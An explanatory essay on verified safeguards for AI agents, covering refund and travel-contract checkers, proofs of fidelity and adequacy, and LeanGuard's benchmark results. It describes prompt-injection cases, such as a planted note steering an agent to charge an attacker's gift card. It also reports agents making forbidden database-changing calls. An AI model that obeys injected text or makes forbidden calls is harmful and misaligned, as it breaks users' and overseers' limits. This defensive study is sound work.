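# How verified safeguards for AI agents depend on unverified information about the world

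## What a verified safeguard checks, and what it takes as given

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, often over many steps. It can look up an order, send an email or pay a bill. It requests each action with a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments, such as a payee and an amount. Developers write instructions about which calls an agent should avoid, but a model can misread them or follow other text instead. Attackers exploit this by planting commands in web pages and emails that the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection.

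Some developers therefore place a separate program, the checker, between the agent and its tools. The checker compares every tool call with a policy, a set of rules in a formal language, and blocks any call that breaks them. If the checker works by proof or by exact computation, its developers can offer a mathematical guarantee that no forbidden call will run. But most useful policies mention the world outside the computer, and for these the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the information the checker gets from databases, sensors, other software and people.

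### A refund request, step by step

Suppose a customer has posted a faulty kettle back to an online shop and now asks the shop's support agent for a refund. The agent finds the order and calls the tool refund_order with one argument, the order number 1182. The tool refunds the full price to the card used for the purchase. The shop's policy allows the call on three conditions: the person asking owns the order, the order has the status "returned", and the customer has confirmed this particular refund.

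The host software, which runs the agent, pauses the call and collects what the checker needs. An adapter, a small program that translates the shop's records into the terms of the policy, reads from the database that order 1182 belongs to account 77 and has the status "returned". The login system lists the person in the chat as the holder of account 77. A confirmation screen that the agent cannot operate shows the customer the order and the amount. The customer presses "yes", and the host stores this as a confirmation of this refund only. The checker compares the account numbers, checks that the status is the required one, finds the matching confirmation, and returns "allow", so the shop pays the refund. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind for retail, airline and telecom agents.

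The verdict rested on four statements about the world:

| Input fact | Where the checker got it | Who or what supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| The person asking holds account 77 | Login system | Whoever typed the password |
| Account 77 owns order 1182 | Orders database, through the adapter | The checkout software, on the day of the sale |
| Order 1182 has come back | Orders database, through the adapter | A warehouse worker who scanned a parcel |
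| The customer agreed to this refund | Confirmation screen | Whoever pressed the button |

Statements like these are input facts, which the checker takes as given. Whatever supplies an input fact is its data source. Suppose the warehouse worker scanned the wrong parcel. The kettle is still in the customer's kitchen, but the database lists it as returned, so the checker allows the refund as before. A proof that the checker applies the policy correctly still holds, because the checker correctly applied the policy to the status it was given. The order's status was an unverified input, meaning an input fact that neither the proof nor any independent check shows to be true.

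The design guards against a misled agent, because the agent supplies none of the four facts. If someone hides a note in the order's gift message claiming that the customer has already approved, the agent may well believe it, but the checker uses only the confirmation record. A well-designed checker also fails closed, meaning it refuses the action when a fact it needs is missing or malformed, so a blank status field blocks the refund. Failing closed doesn't help with the wrongly scanned parcel, because the checker can't tell a false "returned" from a true one.

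Engineers use the term "trusted components" for the parts of a system whose failure would void its guarantee. These include the checker, the adapter, the login system, the confirmation screen, the orders database and everyone who can write to that database. In the kettle case, the checker is probably the smallest of these, and it is the only one that anyone has verified.

### Proofs, sandboxes and filters

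The refund checker is a filter on tool calls. It evaluates the rules itself, one call at a time, and returns yes or no. Sankar and colleagues describe several similar filters. Progent uses symbolic constraints on tool calls to limit an agent to the privileges it needs, AgentSpec gives developers a small language for specifying triggers, conditions and responses, and FORGE states its policies in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. How much outside information a filter needs depends on the rule. Checking a cap of 100 euros per payment requires only the call itself, while checking a rule about returned goods requires information from a warehouse.

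Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) argue in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that filters are weak because whoever writes the rules must work out in advance every situation in which a permitted action could do harm. With a self-driving car, anyone can state that a crash is unsafe, but it is much harder to turn that into rules about when the car may brake or accelerate. Ciliberto and colleagues propose that people state only what must stay true, and that the agent show that each call keeps it true. As in other safeguards that attach proofs to actions, the agent submits a proof with every tool call, here written in a formal language. A program called the Airlock works out for itself what the proof must establish, checks it, and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Finding a proof may take the agent a long search, but checking one is quick.

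The running example is a travel contract between a family and an agency's agent. Spending must stay within 2,000 euros, the passport may go only to the consulate, and every booked hotel must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the required statement is false and cannot be proved. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock keeps the first answer on record. Another hotel gets an 8, and the agent books it for 900 euros.

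The budget clause and the hotel clause depend on different outside information. The Airlock can check the budget clause by adding up commitments from its own records, given an accurate description of what the booking tool charges. For the hotel clause, it needs a rating from what the contract calls an expert, in this case a language model with a fixed prompt that looks at photos and reviews. The parties agree at signing to treat the expert's verdict as true, so the proof establishes that the hotel's recorded rating is 8 but not that the rating is accurate.

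Ciliberto and colleagues require a proof for each individual call. *No Certificate, No Execution* (Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi, 2026) requires a certificate for the agent's whole planned sequence of steps, because steps that are each allowed can add up to something forbidden. For example, if a policy permits five queries to a protected database within some period, six queries break it, even though each would pass on its own. In their design, one program proposes the sequence, another certifies it, and a third executes only what has a certificate. Their payment example also shows how much the certificate depends on outside information, since an instruction to pay can be well formed while the approval behind it is out of date or the payee's account number has changed.

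The Airlock also illustrates the remaining family, monitors around a sandbox. The agent runs in a sandbox, a sealed environment, and the monitor controls what crosses its boundary. In the travel contract, the Airlock holds the passport, and the agent can reach the outside only through the contract's tools. If a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to a strange address, the call fails because that address is not on the approved list, so the Airlock does not have to recognize the email as an attack. Both parties can use attestation to confirm beforehand which software the Airlock is running. Attestation is signed evidence, usually backed by hardware, that particular software ran. It does not establish that the address on the approved list really reaches the consulate, which somebody had to look up.

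### Older designs behind these safeguards

All of these safeguards descend from an idea in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the United States Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but its existing machines could not stop a determined user from taking control. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. The panel required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that every access go through it, and that it be small enough to analyze and test completely. A Honeywell operating system of the time had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to meet the size requirement.

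The panel acknowledged that the monitor assumes the system has correctly identified every user at all times, guards and locks protect the equipment, and nobody interferes with the communication lines. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) puts the users' clearances in a separate authorization mechanism, which specifies what each person may see. So the 1972 monitor already allowed or denied access based on entries that somebody else had made. But those entries were few and administrative, and a security office could maintain them.

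A quarter of a century later, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) described a way for a computer to safely run a stranger's program while relying on almost nothing from outside. The receiving computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that the program may touch only certain parts of memory. The stranger sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver works backwards through the program's instructions to derive the exact statement that needs proving. Each instruction that reads from memory adds the requirement that its address be readable, and each instruction that writes adds the requirement that its address be writable. The receiver then checks that the enclosed proof establishes this statement. If an attacker alters the program or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe. Necula stresses that the receiver can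 do all this "without consulting any external agents".

His case was easier than the refund because of what the policy was about. Which memory addresses a program will touch is a property of the program, and the checker had the whole program in front of it. The one further ingredient was a precondition, a statement of how things stand when the program starts. An example in Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, has an operating system that keeps a two-word table entry for each user, a tag followed by a data word. The visiting program may read both words and may overwrite the data word only if the tag is not zero. Apart from a bound on the size of r₀, the precondition reads:

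readable(r₀) ∧ readable(r₀ + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 → writable(r₀ + 8))

Here r₀ holds the address of the table entry. The proof takes this as given, much as the refund checker takes the order's status as given. But the operating system that checks the proof had itself put the address there a moment earlier. Necula and Lee tested packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic, and checking took between 1 and 3 milliseconds. The proof still relies on the physical chip behaving like a simplified model of the processor, which is a modest assumption about a mass-produced object. By contrast, analyzing the text "refund_order 1182" cannot establish whether a kettle is in a warehouse.

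Designers of access control for large organizations, by contrast, let policies depend on more and more outside information. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the American standards agency NIST, describes the result. A hospital can allow all nurse practitioners in cardiology to view the records of heart patients without listing any nurse or patient by name. The system bases each decision on attributes such as the person's job and department, the type of file, and perhaps the time of day or the current threat level. The security department may be the authority on clearances and human resources on names, while a file gets its attributes from its creator or an automatic scanning tool.

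The parts of such a system have standard names in XACML, a policy language that the standards consortium OASIS first adopted as a standard in 2003. A policy enforcement point stops or passes the request, a policy decision point evaluates the rules, and a policy information point "acts as a source of attribute values". In the refund case, the host is the enforcement point, the checker is the decision point, and the database adapter, login system and confirmation screen are information points. The definition of an information point does not require the values it supplies to be true.

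Hu and colleagues count it as an advantage that an organization can change access decisions by changing attribute values, without editing the rules. An intruder who can write to the attribute store can change access decisions the same way. The guide suggests binding attributes to files cryptographically so that the system can detect later changes, but this doesn't catch an attribute that was wrong when someone attached it. The guide also assumes that each user has a trusted identity, as Anderson's panel did in 1972.

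### Three ways the guarantee can fail

A verified safeguard may let harm through because its checker has a bug or because a tool call reaches the outside world by a route that bypasses the checker. Formal methods are most effective against these kinds of failure. For instance, Sankar and colleagues proved that their checker's verdicts always agree with a separately written logical definition of the policy language.

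The checker may also work perfectly but enforce a flawed policy. The kettle shop's three conditions, for example, do not prevent a second refund on order 1182 if the status stays "returned" after the first. A policy is adequate if records that obey it imply the protection people wanted, and the shop's policy is not. Ciliberto and colleagues concede that enforcement cannot repair a flawed agreement, and they rely on reviewed templates for common kinds of contract. Review is slow and fallible, but a shop can do it before any money moves.

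A false input fact can lead to a wrong action even when the checker and the policy are both correct. For example, a shop might refund a kettle it does not have because a worker scanned the wrong box. This is a failure of fidelity, the condition that the checker's records correctly describe the world.

Whether a failure counts as a wrong policy or a false fact depends partly on how the rule is worded. If the family's hotel has a recorded rating of 8 but is unfit for children, the policy is at fault, because the contract requires only a recorded rating of 7 or more and the record is accurate. If the contract had required a hotel that suits families, the checker would have received a false fact, though the family would be in the same hotel. A designer can make a system appear to have no unverified inputs by writing every rule about records, so a reader of a safety claim should check whether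 the designer has done this.

The three failures also differ in when anyone can look for them. A checker and a policy stay the same from one call to the next, so a careful team can examine them once. Ciliberto and colleagues hope that one justification for the tools connecting the Airlock to the world can likewise serve every agent that uses them, since the assumptions about the tools do not depend on the agent. That seems right for how a tool is built but less convincing for what it reports on a given day, because a review of the warehouse scanner in January cannot cover which box somebody points it at in March.

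## When a proof about records protects the world

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, the source of the family's travel contract, Ciliberto and colleagues prove one theorem about records and another about the world. The theorem about the world needs two extra assumptions, fidelity and adequacy, and the paper gives a formula for each.

### From the contract to an executed call

A contract in this framework starts from the possible states of the records. A state s lists whatever the contract refers to, such as the euros committed so far, who has received the passport, and which hotels have a rating from the contract's appointed expert. The clauses form a condition C, and C(s) means that state s obeys all of them. The contract also specifies the tools the agent may use and View(s), the part of the state that the agent may see. For example, the agency's agent sees the task records but not the contents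 of the passport.

Each tool comes with a model, D(i, s, s′), which holds if a call with input i that starts in state s might pass through or end in state s′. In the model of a payment tool, the ledger either stays unchanged or gains the new payment. A model must also include changes that the tool doesn't cause, such as an email that arrives during the call. Leaving out a state that does occur can make a proof worthless, whereas including states that never occur only makes proofs harder to find.

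When the agent requests a call with input i after seeing the view v, the Airlock writes down the statement that needs proving, which Ciliberto and colleagues call the obligation:

for every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s): some s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′), and every such s′ satisfies C(s′)

"Active" means that the contract has started and not yet ended. The agent must show that the call obeys every clause in every situation it cannot rule out, for every outcome in the model. Some s′ must also exist, because if the model allowed no outcome for a call, "every outcome obeys the contract" would be trivially true, and the Airlock would run a call whose effects nobody had described.

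For a payment of up to q euros, with b(s) euros already committed and a budget of B, the obligation reduces to b(s) + q ≤ B. An agent with a budget of 2,000 euros that has committed 900 and wants to commit another 540 has to prove that 900 + 540 ≤ 2,000. If the view showed only that earlier commitments lay between 900 and 1,500 euros, the agent would have to prove the inequality for the whole range. It could not, because 1,500 + 540 is 2,040, which exceeds the budget.

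If the proof is correct, the Airlock runs that tool with that input once. But the records may change while the agent is finding a proof. Between the agent's calls, the Airlock runs its own control routine, which waits, corrects something or closes the contract, for instance by refunding the agency's 300-euro fee to the family at the deadline. The agent therefore states in its request how many of these control steps can run without invalidating its proof, and the proof must cover every state they might lead to. If the agent takes too long, its request lapses and it must start again from a newer view.

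### One theorem about records, another about the world

Theorem 1 rests on four conditions. The proof checker must accept only true statements. The tool models must cover every change to the records that can occur during an operation. The control routine must start the contract in a state that obeys the clauses and must not break them afterwards. Finally, the Airlock must run its procedure as written, so that nobody can swap the payee after the proof check. Given these conditions, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits,

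C(s(τ)) holds at every moment τ from the start of the contract until it closes.

The argument goes one operation at a time. Each call begins in a state that obeys C. The accepted proof shows that every outcome in the model obeys C, and the model covers every outcome that can occur. The records therefore obey C throughout the call, and the next operation also begins in a state that obeys C. This holds even if the agent is hijacked or dishonest, because the checker rejects any purported proof of a false statement.

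The argument so far establishes nothing about charges on a card. To include them, Ciliberto and colleagues let w stand for a state of the world, including what the hotels have charged, which payment instructions are outstanding and what the consulate has received. Safe(w) means that w has the protection the parties wanted, for example that total charges are at most 2,000 euros. The relation ρ(w, s) holds when the records s correctly describe w. The description may be loose, so an entry of "at most 927 euros" correctly describes a charge of 910 euros.

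Fidelity is the assumption that this link survives:

ρ(w, s) ∧ enabled(i, s) ∧ E(i, w, s, w′, s′) → ρ(w′, s′)

enabled(i, s) means that the tool's model covers a call with input i from state s. E(i, w, s, w′, s′) means that such a call, starting with the world at w and the records at s, can in fact reach world w′ and records s′ at some moment. In words, if the records describe the world when a call begins, they still describe it at every moment during the call, whatever happens. Another condition requires the records to describe the world when the contract starts.

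Adequacy is shorter:

ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) → Safe(w)

Theorem 3 adds two assumptions, fidelity and adequacy, to the earlier four. Fidelity means that the records describe the world. Adequacy means that if the records describe the world and obey the contract, the world is safe. Under all six assumptions, Safe(w(τ)) holds at every moment τ until the contract closes. Theorem 1 gives C(s(τ)) and fidelity gives ρ(w(τ), s(τ)), so Safe(w(τ)) follows by adequacy.

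The two assumptions need different kinds of support. Once somebody has written out ρ, C and Safe, adequacy is a mathematical statement, and in simple cases it follows by arithmetic. But no proof can settle whether Safe expresses what the parties wanted. For example, Ciliberto and colleagues mention a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. Fidelity is harder to specify because it contains E, and nobody has a complete list of the things that can happen to a hotel booking. Any proof of fidelity must start from premises about banks, hotels and mail servers, and the evidence for those premises comes from outside mathematics.

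The agent itself can make the records inaccurate. Suppose the agency's agent knew the family's card number and could pay a hotel directly. Money would leave the account but the ledger would not change, so the ledger would no longer match the account. A tool model that allowed for more possible changes would not help, because tool models describe changes to the records, and this payment doesn't change them. The sandbox stops the agent from paying directly. Under the further assumption that the agent is isolated, Ciliberto and colleagues prove that an argument for fidelity made once, with no agent running, also holds for every agent.

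They supply a version of the framework and its proofs that Lean, a program for checking mathematics, can verify. They have not measured how often fidelity holds in a running system and leave practical evaluation to later work.

### A 2,000-euro budget and a 3% fee

In the family's contract, the amount recorded for each booking is the maximum charge, including fees. Suppose a less careful developer had written a booking tool that records only the listed price of each room, and the card company adds a 3% fee. The agent books three nights.

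| Night | Listed price | Charge with 3% fee | Total on record | Total charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900.00 | 927.00 | 900.00 | 927.00 |
| 2 | 540.00 | 556.20 | 1,440.00 | 1,483.20 |
| 3 | 540.00 | 556.20 | 1,980.00 | 2,039.40 |

Before the third booking, the agent proves that 1,440 + 540 ≤ 2,000. The proof is correct, and the Airlock accepts it. The records satisfy the contract at every moment, as Theorem 1 guarantees, but the family is 39.40 euros over its budget.

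The failed assumption is fidelity, if ρ means that the recorded total is at least the total charged. It failed on the first night, when the ledger showed 900 euros against a charge of 927, although the family was still well within its budget. Anyone could have caught the error before it cost anything by comparing the card statement with the ledger after one booking.

The developer could instead define ρ so that the ledger represents only room prices. The ledger is then accurate, but adequacy fails, because room prices totalling 1,980 euros are compatible with charges above 2,000. The family loses the same 39.40 euros, but the mistake is easier to find. Anyone who tries to prove adequacy before signing will fail because the ledger omits fees, provided their description of the world includes them.

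Ciliberto and colleagues repair this kind of ledger by recording a limit that the payment provider enforces. The agent pays with single-use virtual cards, for example, each with a maximum amount. For payment number j, let r be the limit in the ledger, u the limit that the provider has set, and a the amount charged so far. The ledger describes the world if, for every j,

aⱼ(w) ≤ uⱼ(w) ≤ rⱼ(s)

Across all payments, total charges are at most the total on record, and the contract keeps that total at or below 2,000, so adequacy follows by arithmetic. In the example, the agent requests cards with limits of 927 and 556.20 euros for the first two nights, which puts 1,483.20 on record. To book the third night, it would have to prove that 1,483.20 + 556.20 ≤ 2,000, which is false, so the booking doesn't go through. The agent can still book a room with a listed price of up to 501.74 euros.

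The Airlock also enters the limit in the ledger before it requests the card from the provider, because a hotel might charge the card before any acknowledgement comes back. It never removes or lowers an entry, even if the request times out. The entries therefore still cover charges that arrive after the contract has closed, but if a hotel charges no fee, 27 euros of the first night's limit stay blocked for the rest of the trip.

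The repaired ledger still depends on the input fact that the provider declines any charge above the limit. If the provider tolerates an overrun of 5 euros, the ledger has to record the limit plus 5 euros. But this input fact is much better to rely on than "there are no fees", because one company controls whether it holds, can put it in writing and can let others test it.

### Three ways to support fidelity

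The payment ledger relies on what Ciliberto and colleagues call custody. Only the Airlock holds the credentials for issuing payment instructions, and it registers each instruction before sending it. This lets them prove that every instruction the provider has received is also in the register. The proof assumes that nothing except the payment routine changes the register and that the provider rejects instructions from anyone but the Airlock. If there is a copy of the credentials on the family's laptop, the register can be incomplete without any sign of it. Custody covers only the instructions, and the bound on the charges came from the provider's limits.

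A hotel booking needs a different argument, because the Airlock cannot hold a hotel room in custody. This argument relies on a specified service interface, a written account of which answers a service may give to which requests. The specification might require a booking service to reply with either a rejection or a confirmation that has the requested dates and a price within the requested maximum. The Airlock authenticates each reply and files it under the right request. Ciliberto and colleagues then prove that the service issued every reply on record and that its specification permits each one. The proof assumes that the filing routine works and that the service follows its specification, for which testing can provide evidence.

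A confirmation shows only that the service sent a certain message. If the service confirms room 12 on Monday and the hotel cancels on Tuesday, the record of the confirmation is still true, but the agent no longer has the room. The agent learns even less from a query that times out, and can't conclude that no booking exists.

For the message to show that the room is reserved, the contract needs a condition that the outside world maintains, such as that a hotel keeps every confirmed room until the stated date. Ciliberto and colleagues also give the example of a mailbox. An agent that finds it empty can conclude that no messages are waiting to be processed only if the mail provider never deletes a message before the agent has processed it. The proof requires that the readings match the mailbox at every moment and that everything that happens, including what other people do, preserves the condition.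 The hotel or the mail provider has to uphold the condition, and the Airlock may have no way to detect when they don't.

These arguments rely on facts that are progressively harder for a developer to inspect. Custody depends largely on the Airlock's own code and passwords. An interface depends on a company's software, which outsiders can at least test. Whether a hotel keeps its rooms depends on a manager's decisions in a busy week. Most useful contracts need a mixture of these arguments, and Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording who is responsible for each condition, along with safety margins and expiry dates for facts that change.

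They also show that developers can argue for fidelity one service at a time and reuse the results, as long as running one service has no unexpected effect on another. Developers still have to argue for adequacy across the whole contract. For example, if a family has two payment accounts, each ledger can accurately show less than 2,000 euros of spending while the family spends nearly 4,000 in total.

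### Two worlds behind one confirmation

Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, approach the same gap from the other side, by asking what a safeguard would have to observe in order to decide correctly. They consider a guard, a checker that decides from observations, and they fix the history so far and one proposed action. Let R be a set of possible worlds that includes every world in which this action could come up after this history. Let obs(w) be what the guard observes in world w, and let A(w) mean that the action is acceptable there. They define a guard g* that accepts an observation o under one condition:

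g*(o) = accept if and only if A(w) holds for every w in R with obs(w) = o

A guard is sound if it never accepts the action in a world of R where the action is unacceptable. Alglave and Cousot prove that g* is sound and that no sound guard accepts any possible observation that g* refuses, which makes g* the most permissive sound guard. A guard gives the same answer whenever it receives the same observation, so a sound guard must refuse if the action is unacceptable in even one world that fits the observation. A guard can therefore be right in every case only if no observation fits both a world where the action is acceptable and one where it is not.

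Suppose the agency's agent has the visa and three confirmed nights, and asks the Airlock to release its 300-euro fee. In one world, the hotel is holding a room for the family on the third night. In another, it has sold that room twice and will turn the family away. The booking service sends the same authentic confirmation in both worlds. If the family wants to pay only for rooms that exist, the payment is acceptable only in the first world. A sound guard that receives only the confirmation must therefore refuse the payment in both, even though this denies the fee to an honest agency with a real room.

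A better proof or a smarter checker can't change this. Alglave and Cousot give the example of an app that helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. She edits her draft just before the app marks it as ready, and nothing records the edit. Further computation over the old log can't reveal the change, so the guard needs another data source, in their example a service that watches for edits. Finding the smallest sufficient set of sources is hard in general (the problem is NP-complete), but checking whether a given set suffices is easy if someone can list the possible worlds.

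The travel contract could likewise add a query to the hotel's own reservation system, if the hotel allows one and the answer reflects overbooking. Alternatively, it could assume that hotels honor their confirmations, which removes the overbooked world from R. Alglave and Cousot prove that enlarging R can only make the guard stricter, so removing worlds can only make it more permissive. This seems a good way to understand the conditions on hotels and mail providers above, since each one removes some possible worlds so that the safeguard can permit more actions. If the real world is among those removed, the guarantee no longer applies to it.

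g* also accepts any observation that fits no world in R, because "every matching world is acceptable" is then trivially true. It may therefore give permission in a situation the designers failed to imagine, instead of failing closed. Developers can avoid this by adding a rule that refuses unfamiliar observations, and the guard remains sound. That rule doesn't help with the overbooked hotel, because the hotel's confirmation looks familiar.

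Ciliberto and colleagues similarly prove that their obligation is the most permissive safe test given the tool models and the agent's view. They compare it with a fixed rule that caps each of three nights at 600 euros. That rule keeps the trip under the 2,000-euro budget, but it also blocks a first night at 900 followed by two at 500, which would have been within budget. Unlike g*, which ranges over possible worlds, their test ranges over possible records. It is the best test available if fidelity holds, and the hotel example concerns whether fidelity holds.

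### Earlier versions of the distinction

On October 5, 1960, the American missile warning station at Thule in Greenland signaled a large Soviet attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people who met to assess the threat decided that an attack was unlikely, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argues that a proof that the warning program was correct would not have prevented the alarm, because the designers had not allowed for the moon. A proof relates a program to a model of the world, and Smith says that computer science had no theory of how models relate to the world.

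He also describes a false alarm in which an operator mounted a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack, and a backup computer that happened to come into service treated the attack as real. Both incidents were failures of fidelity, because the records showed missiles that did not exist. Mounting the tape was a slip much like the warehouse worker's mistake with the wrong parcel.

Smith warns against avoiding the problem by specifying a system only by its internal actions. Engineers then prove that the program will raise the voltage on a certain wire, but the important requirement is that it launch a missile only if the attack is real.

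In the 1990s Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, two researchers in software requirements, developed a more constructive version. As Ciliberto and colleagues summarize it, a specification is something engineers can build a machine to meet, while a requirement concerns the world in which the machine operates. Facts about that world have to connect them:

specification + properties of the world → requirement

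For the family's budget, the requirement is that the family pays no more than 2,000 euros. The specification is that the ledger stays at or below 2,000 euros, and the property of the world is that the provider declines charges above each limit. Fidelity and adequacy follow this scheme where an untrusted agent chooses the actions and the requirement must hold at every moment.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom the blogger egdaylight groups with Smith and Jackson, wrote that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. If the same is true of agents, people who write contracts should worry about adequacy at least as much as about fidelity. But it may not be true of agents, because an agent can act on many freshly retrieved facts in a day, and fidelity can fail for each one.

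Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, defends verification against a related attack by the philosopher James Fetzer. Paulson accepts that every model simplifies, but he points out that E = mc² is also a mathematical theorem and has had dramatic effects in the real world. He thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who believes that verification makes testing unnecessary. That seems right as a defense of proofs, but the comparison with physics makes most safeguards for agents look more reliable than they are. Physicists have tested relativity for over a century and it doesn't change, but a safeguard may depend on a hotel's overbooking policy, which can change from one week to the next.

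## Facts read from databases and user confirmations

Facts from a shop's own order database seem easier to rely on than a hotel's promise to a family's travel agency, because the agency has no control over the hotel's rooms. LeanGuard, the checker from the refund example, bases its decisions on the company's database, its own journal of earlier events, and records of what the customer confirmed.

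### A call on its way through LeanGuard

Sankar and colleagues illustrate the system with a product exchange at an online shop. A tool returns text containing a planted note that leads the agent to request the exchange without asking the customer and to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card.

The host pauses the call, and the adapter takes a snapshot of the shop's database to work out the facts the policy needs, such as whether the gift card is on the customer's account. It also computes a revision, a short code derived from the data behind the decision. The code changes if that data later changes.

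LeanGuard's policies contain three kinds of rules. A permit marks a call as belonging to an allowed class, a requirement adds a condition that must also be true, and a forbid blocks the call whatever else is true. Rules can refer to the journal through the operators PREVIOUS (something held at the preceding relevant event), ONCE (a matching event happened earlier) and SINCE (a condition has held ever since some event). These operators let a rule require the agent to read the status of a particular order before changing it, and reading another order's status doesn't count.

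Let s be the contents of the database, a the proposed call and H the journal. The adapter computes the evidence o = O(s, a), and the checker decides on the context c = (a, o, H):

D(c) = allow ⇔ (∃p ∈ P: p(c)) ∧ (∀r ∈ R: r(c)) ∧ (∀f ∈ F: ¬f(c)) ∧ ErrorFree(c)

P, R and F are the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to the call. LeanGuard allows the call if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid holds, and no rule produces an error. The last condition makes the checker fail closed. Without it, a rule such as "the order is not cancelled" might evaluate to true only because the status was missing.

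In the example, the call fails two requirements because the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange and the gift card isn't on the account. LeanGuard denies the call and tells the agent which rules the call broke. The agent asks the customer, who confirms on a trusted screen, and LeanGuard allows the new call. LeanGuard records a reservation in the journal before running the tool and adds the outcome afterwards. If the connection drops and nobody knows whether the exchange went through, the reservation stays, so the agent cannot order a second exchange by retrying.

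### What the theorem leaves to the database

Sankar and colleagues prove that for every policy and every context c, if LeanGuard returns "allow", then c satisfies the formula above as a separately written temporal logic defines it. Lean checks the proofs once, when it builds the policy, so individual tool calls need no proof. An agent therefore cannot cause a change that the policy denies, provided that every call that matters passes through LeanGuard and the observations faithfully reflect what Sankar and colleagues call the authoritative environment.

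The authoritative environment here is the shop's database, so the condition concerns only the step from s to o, in which the adapter reports what the database contains, and not the earlier step from the world to s. Both conditions of the theorem hold for the wrongly scanned parcel, because the adapter correctly reports the database entry "returned". Fidelity in Ciliberto and colleagues' sense requires both steps to be right.

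Engineers can at least test the adapter. In the trials, faults in how it handled the precision of prices raised errors, and because the system fails closed, it blocked 72 calls. The refusals made these faults easy to notice. If an adapter instead read the wrong column and found a plausible number there, it would raise no error, and the proof would not detect the mistake.

The proof also takes the policy as given. For the customer-service tests, a language model drafted the rules from the written policies of a shop, an airline and a telecom company, and people corrected the drafts. This produced 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean.

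### What the checks stopped and what they cost

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks from τ²-bench. In this benchmark, a language model plays a customer and the agent must follow a written company policy. Without a guard, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. Half of these broke a rule about the order of events, such as identifying the customer before acting on an account. The real number may be higher, because a replay cannot show whether a customer had consented.

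With LeanGuard, the agents carried out no calls that the policy forbids. This is true by construction, since LeanGuard runs only the calls it allows and the count uses the same policy. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a guard and 70.9% when LeanGuard explained its refusals, a difference that could be due to chance. When LeanGuard refused calls without explaining why, they completed 68.9%, a statistically significant drop.

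The second benchmark, DTap, tests agents against deliberate attacks. A direct injection puts the malicious instruction in the request, and an indirect one puts it in material that the agent's tools return. The table gives success rates without and with LeanGuard.

| Domains | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | Legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 57.9% → 5.9% | 22.3% → 3.8% | 53.1% → 12.5% |
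| All except medical | 59.9% → 2.5% | 15.4% → 4.5% | 60.2% → 24.3% |
| Telecom only | 55.1% → 2.4% | 13.0% → 1.2% | 75.1% → 75.3% |

Legitimate work suffered so badly because the deployment was read-only. The agents had permission to read the customer's own records and public data, but nobody had issued any permission or confirmation for writing. In travel, finance and legal work, the success rates of legitimate tasks and direct attacks both fell to zero, and a rule that refused every write would probably have done about as well. Telecom is a fairer test because its legitimate tasks rarely require a write. In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard had allowed no call that changed anything, and the harm came from what the agent said, such as misstating a bill.

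These figures are weak evidence of how many legitimate cases agents lose because LeanGuard fails closed on a missing fact. Agents lost 1,918 legitimate cases that they had solved without a guard. In 992 of them, LeanGuard first refused to register a patient, and in 810 it first refused a write that nobody had authorized. Only 103 cases, about 5%, had a first refusal caused by a missing or malformed fact or by a call whose effect LeanGuard couldn't determine, such as a general shell command. But these counts cover only the first refusal in each case, so a deployment that allowed writes might run into many more missing facts later in a task.

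Agents can recover from some refusals. On τ²-bench, they later met the missing requirement and repeated the action successfully 48 times when the refusal included an explanation, compared with 34 times when it didn't. Sankar and colleagues also replayed 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument and had Lean search for a similar call that it could prove permissible. Lean found one for 88 of the 252, most often a call that sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these corrections, and each proof applies only to the snapshot it started from.

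### Simpler gates over the same kind of data

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested a much lighter design on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. They wrote four gates, small Python functions that take the proposed call and the current database and return "allow" or "reject". One gate blocks cancellations that the fare rules don't allow, and another blocks any change to the number of passengers. The design includes no proof. The gates also fail open, so if a gate crashes, the call runs. Reddy and colleagues chose this to keep bugs in the gates from blocking legitimate work, but a malformed record can then disable a check by crashing its gate.

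The gates raised the share of tasks that GPT-4o mini completed from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave nearly the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% in a test of the same size, which Reddy and colleagues did not repeat. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, including ones that the policy forbids, and a forbidden write usually causes the task to fail. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

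The retail tools already reject many forbidden requests. With a set of gates added, retail success went from 62.5% to 57.8%. The difference could be chance, although a bug in one gate did block some corrected requests. With LeanGuard, success similarly rose slightly for the airline (68.8% to 71.2%) but fell in retail (73.9% to 66.0%). Part of the retail drop probably comes from a LeanGuard rule that lets an agent modify each order only once, which is stricter than the benchmark's policy.

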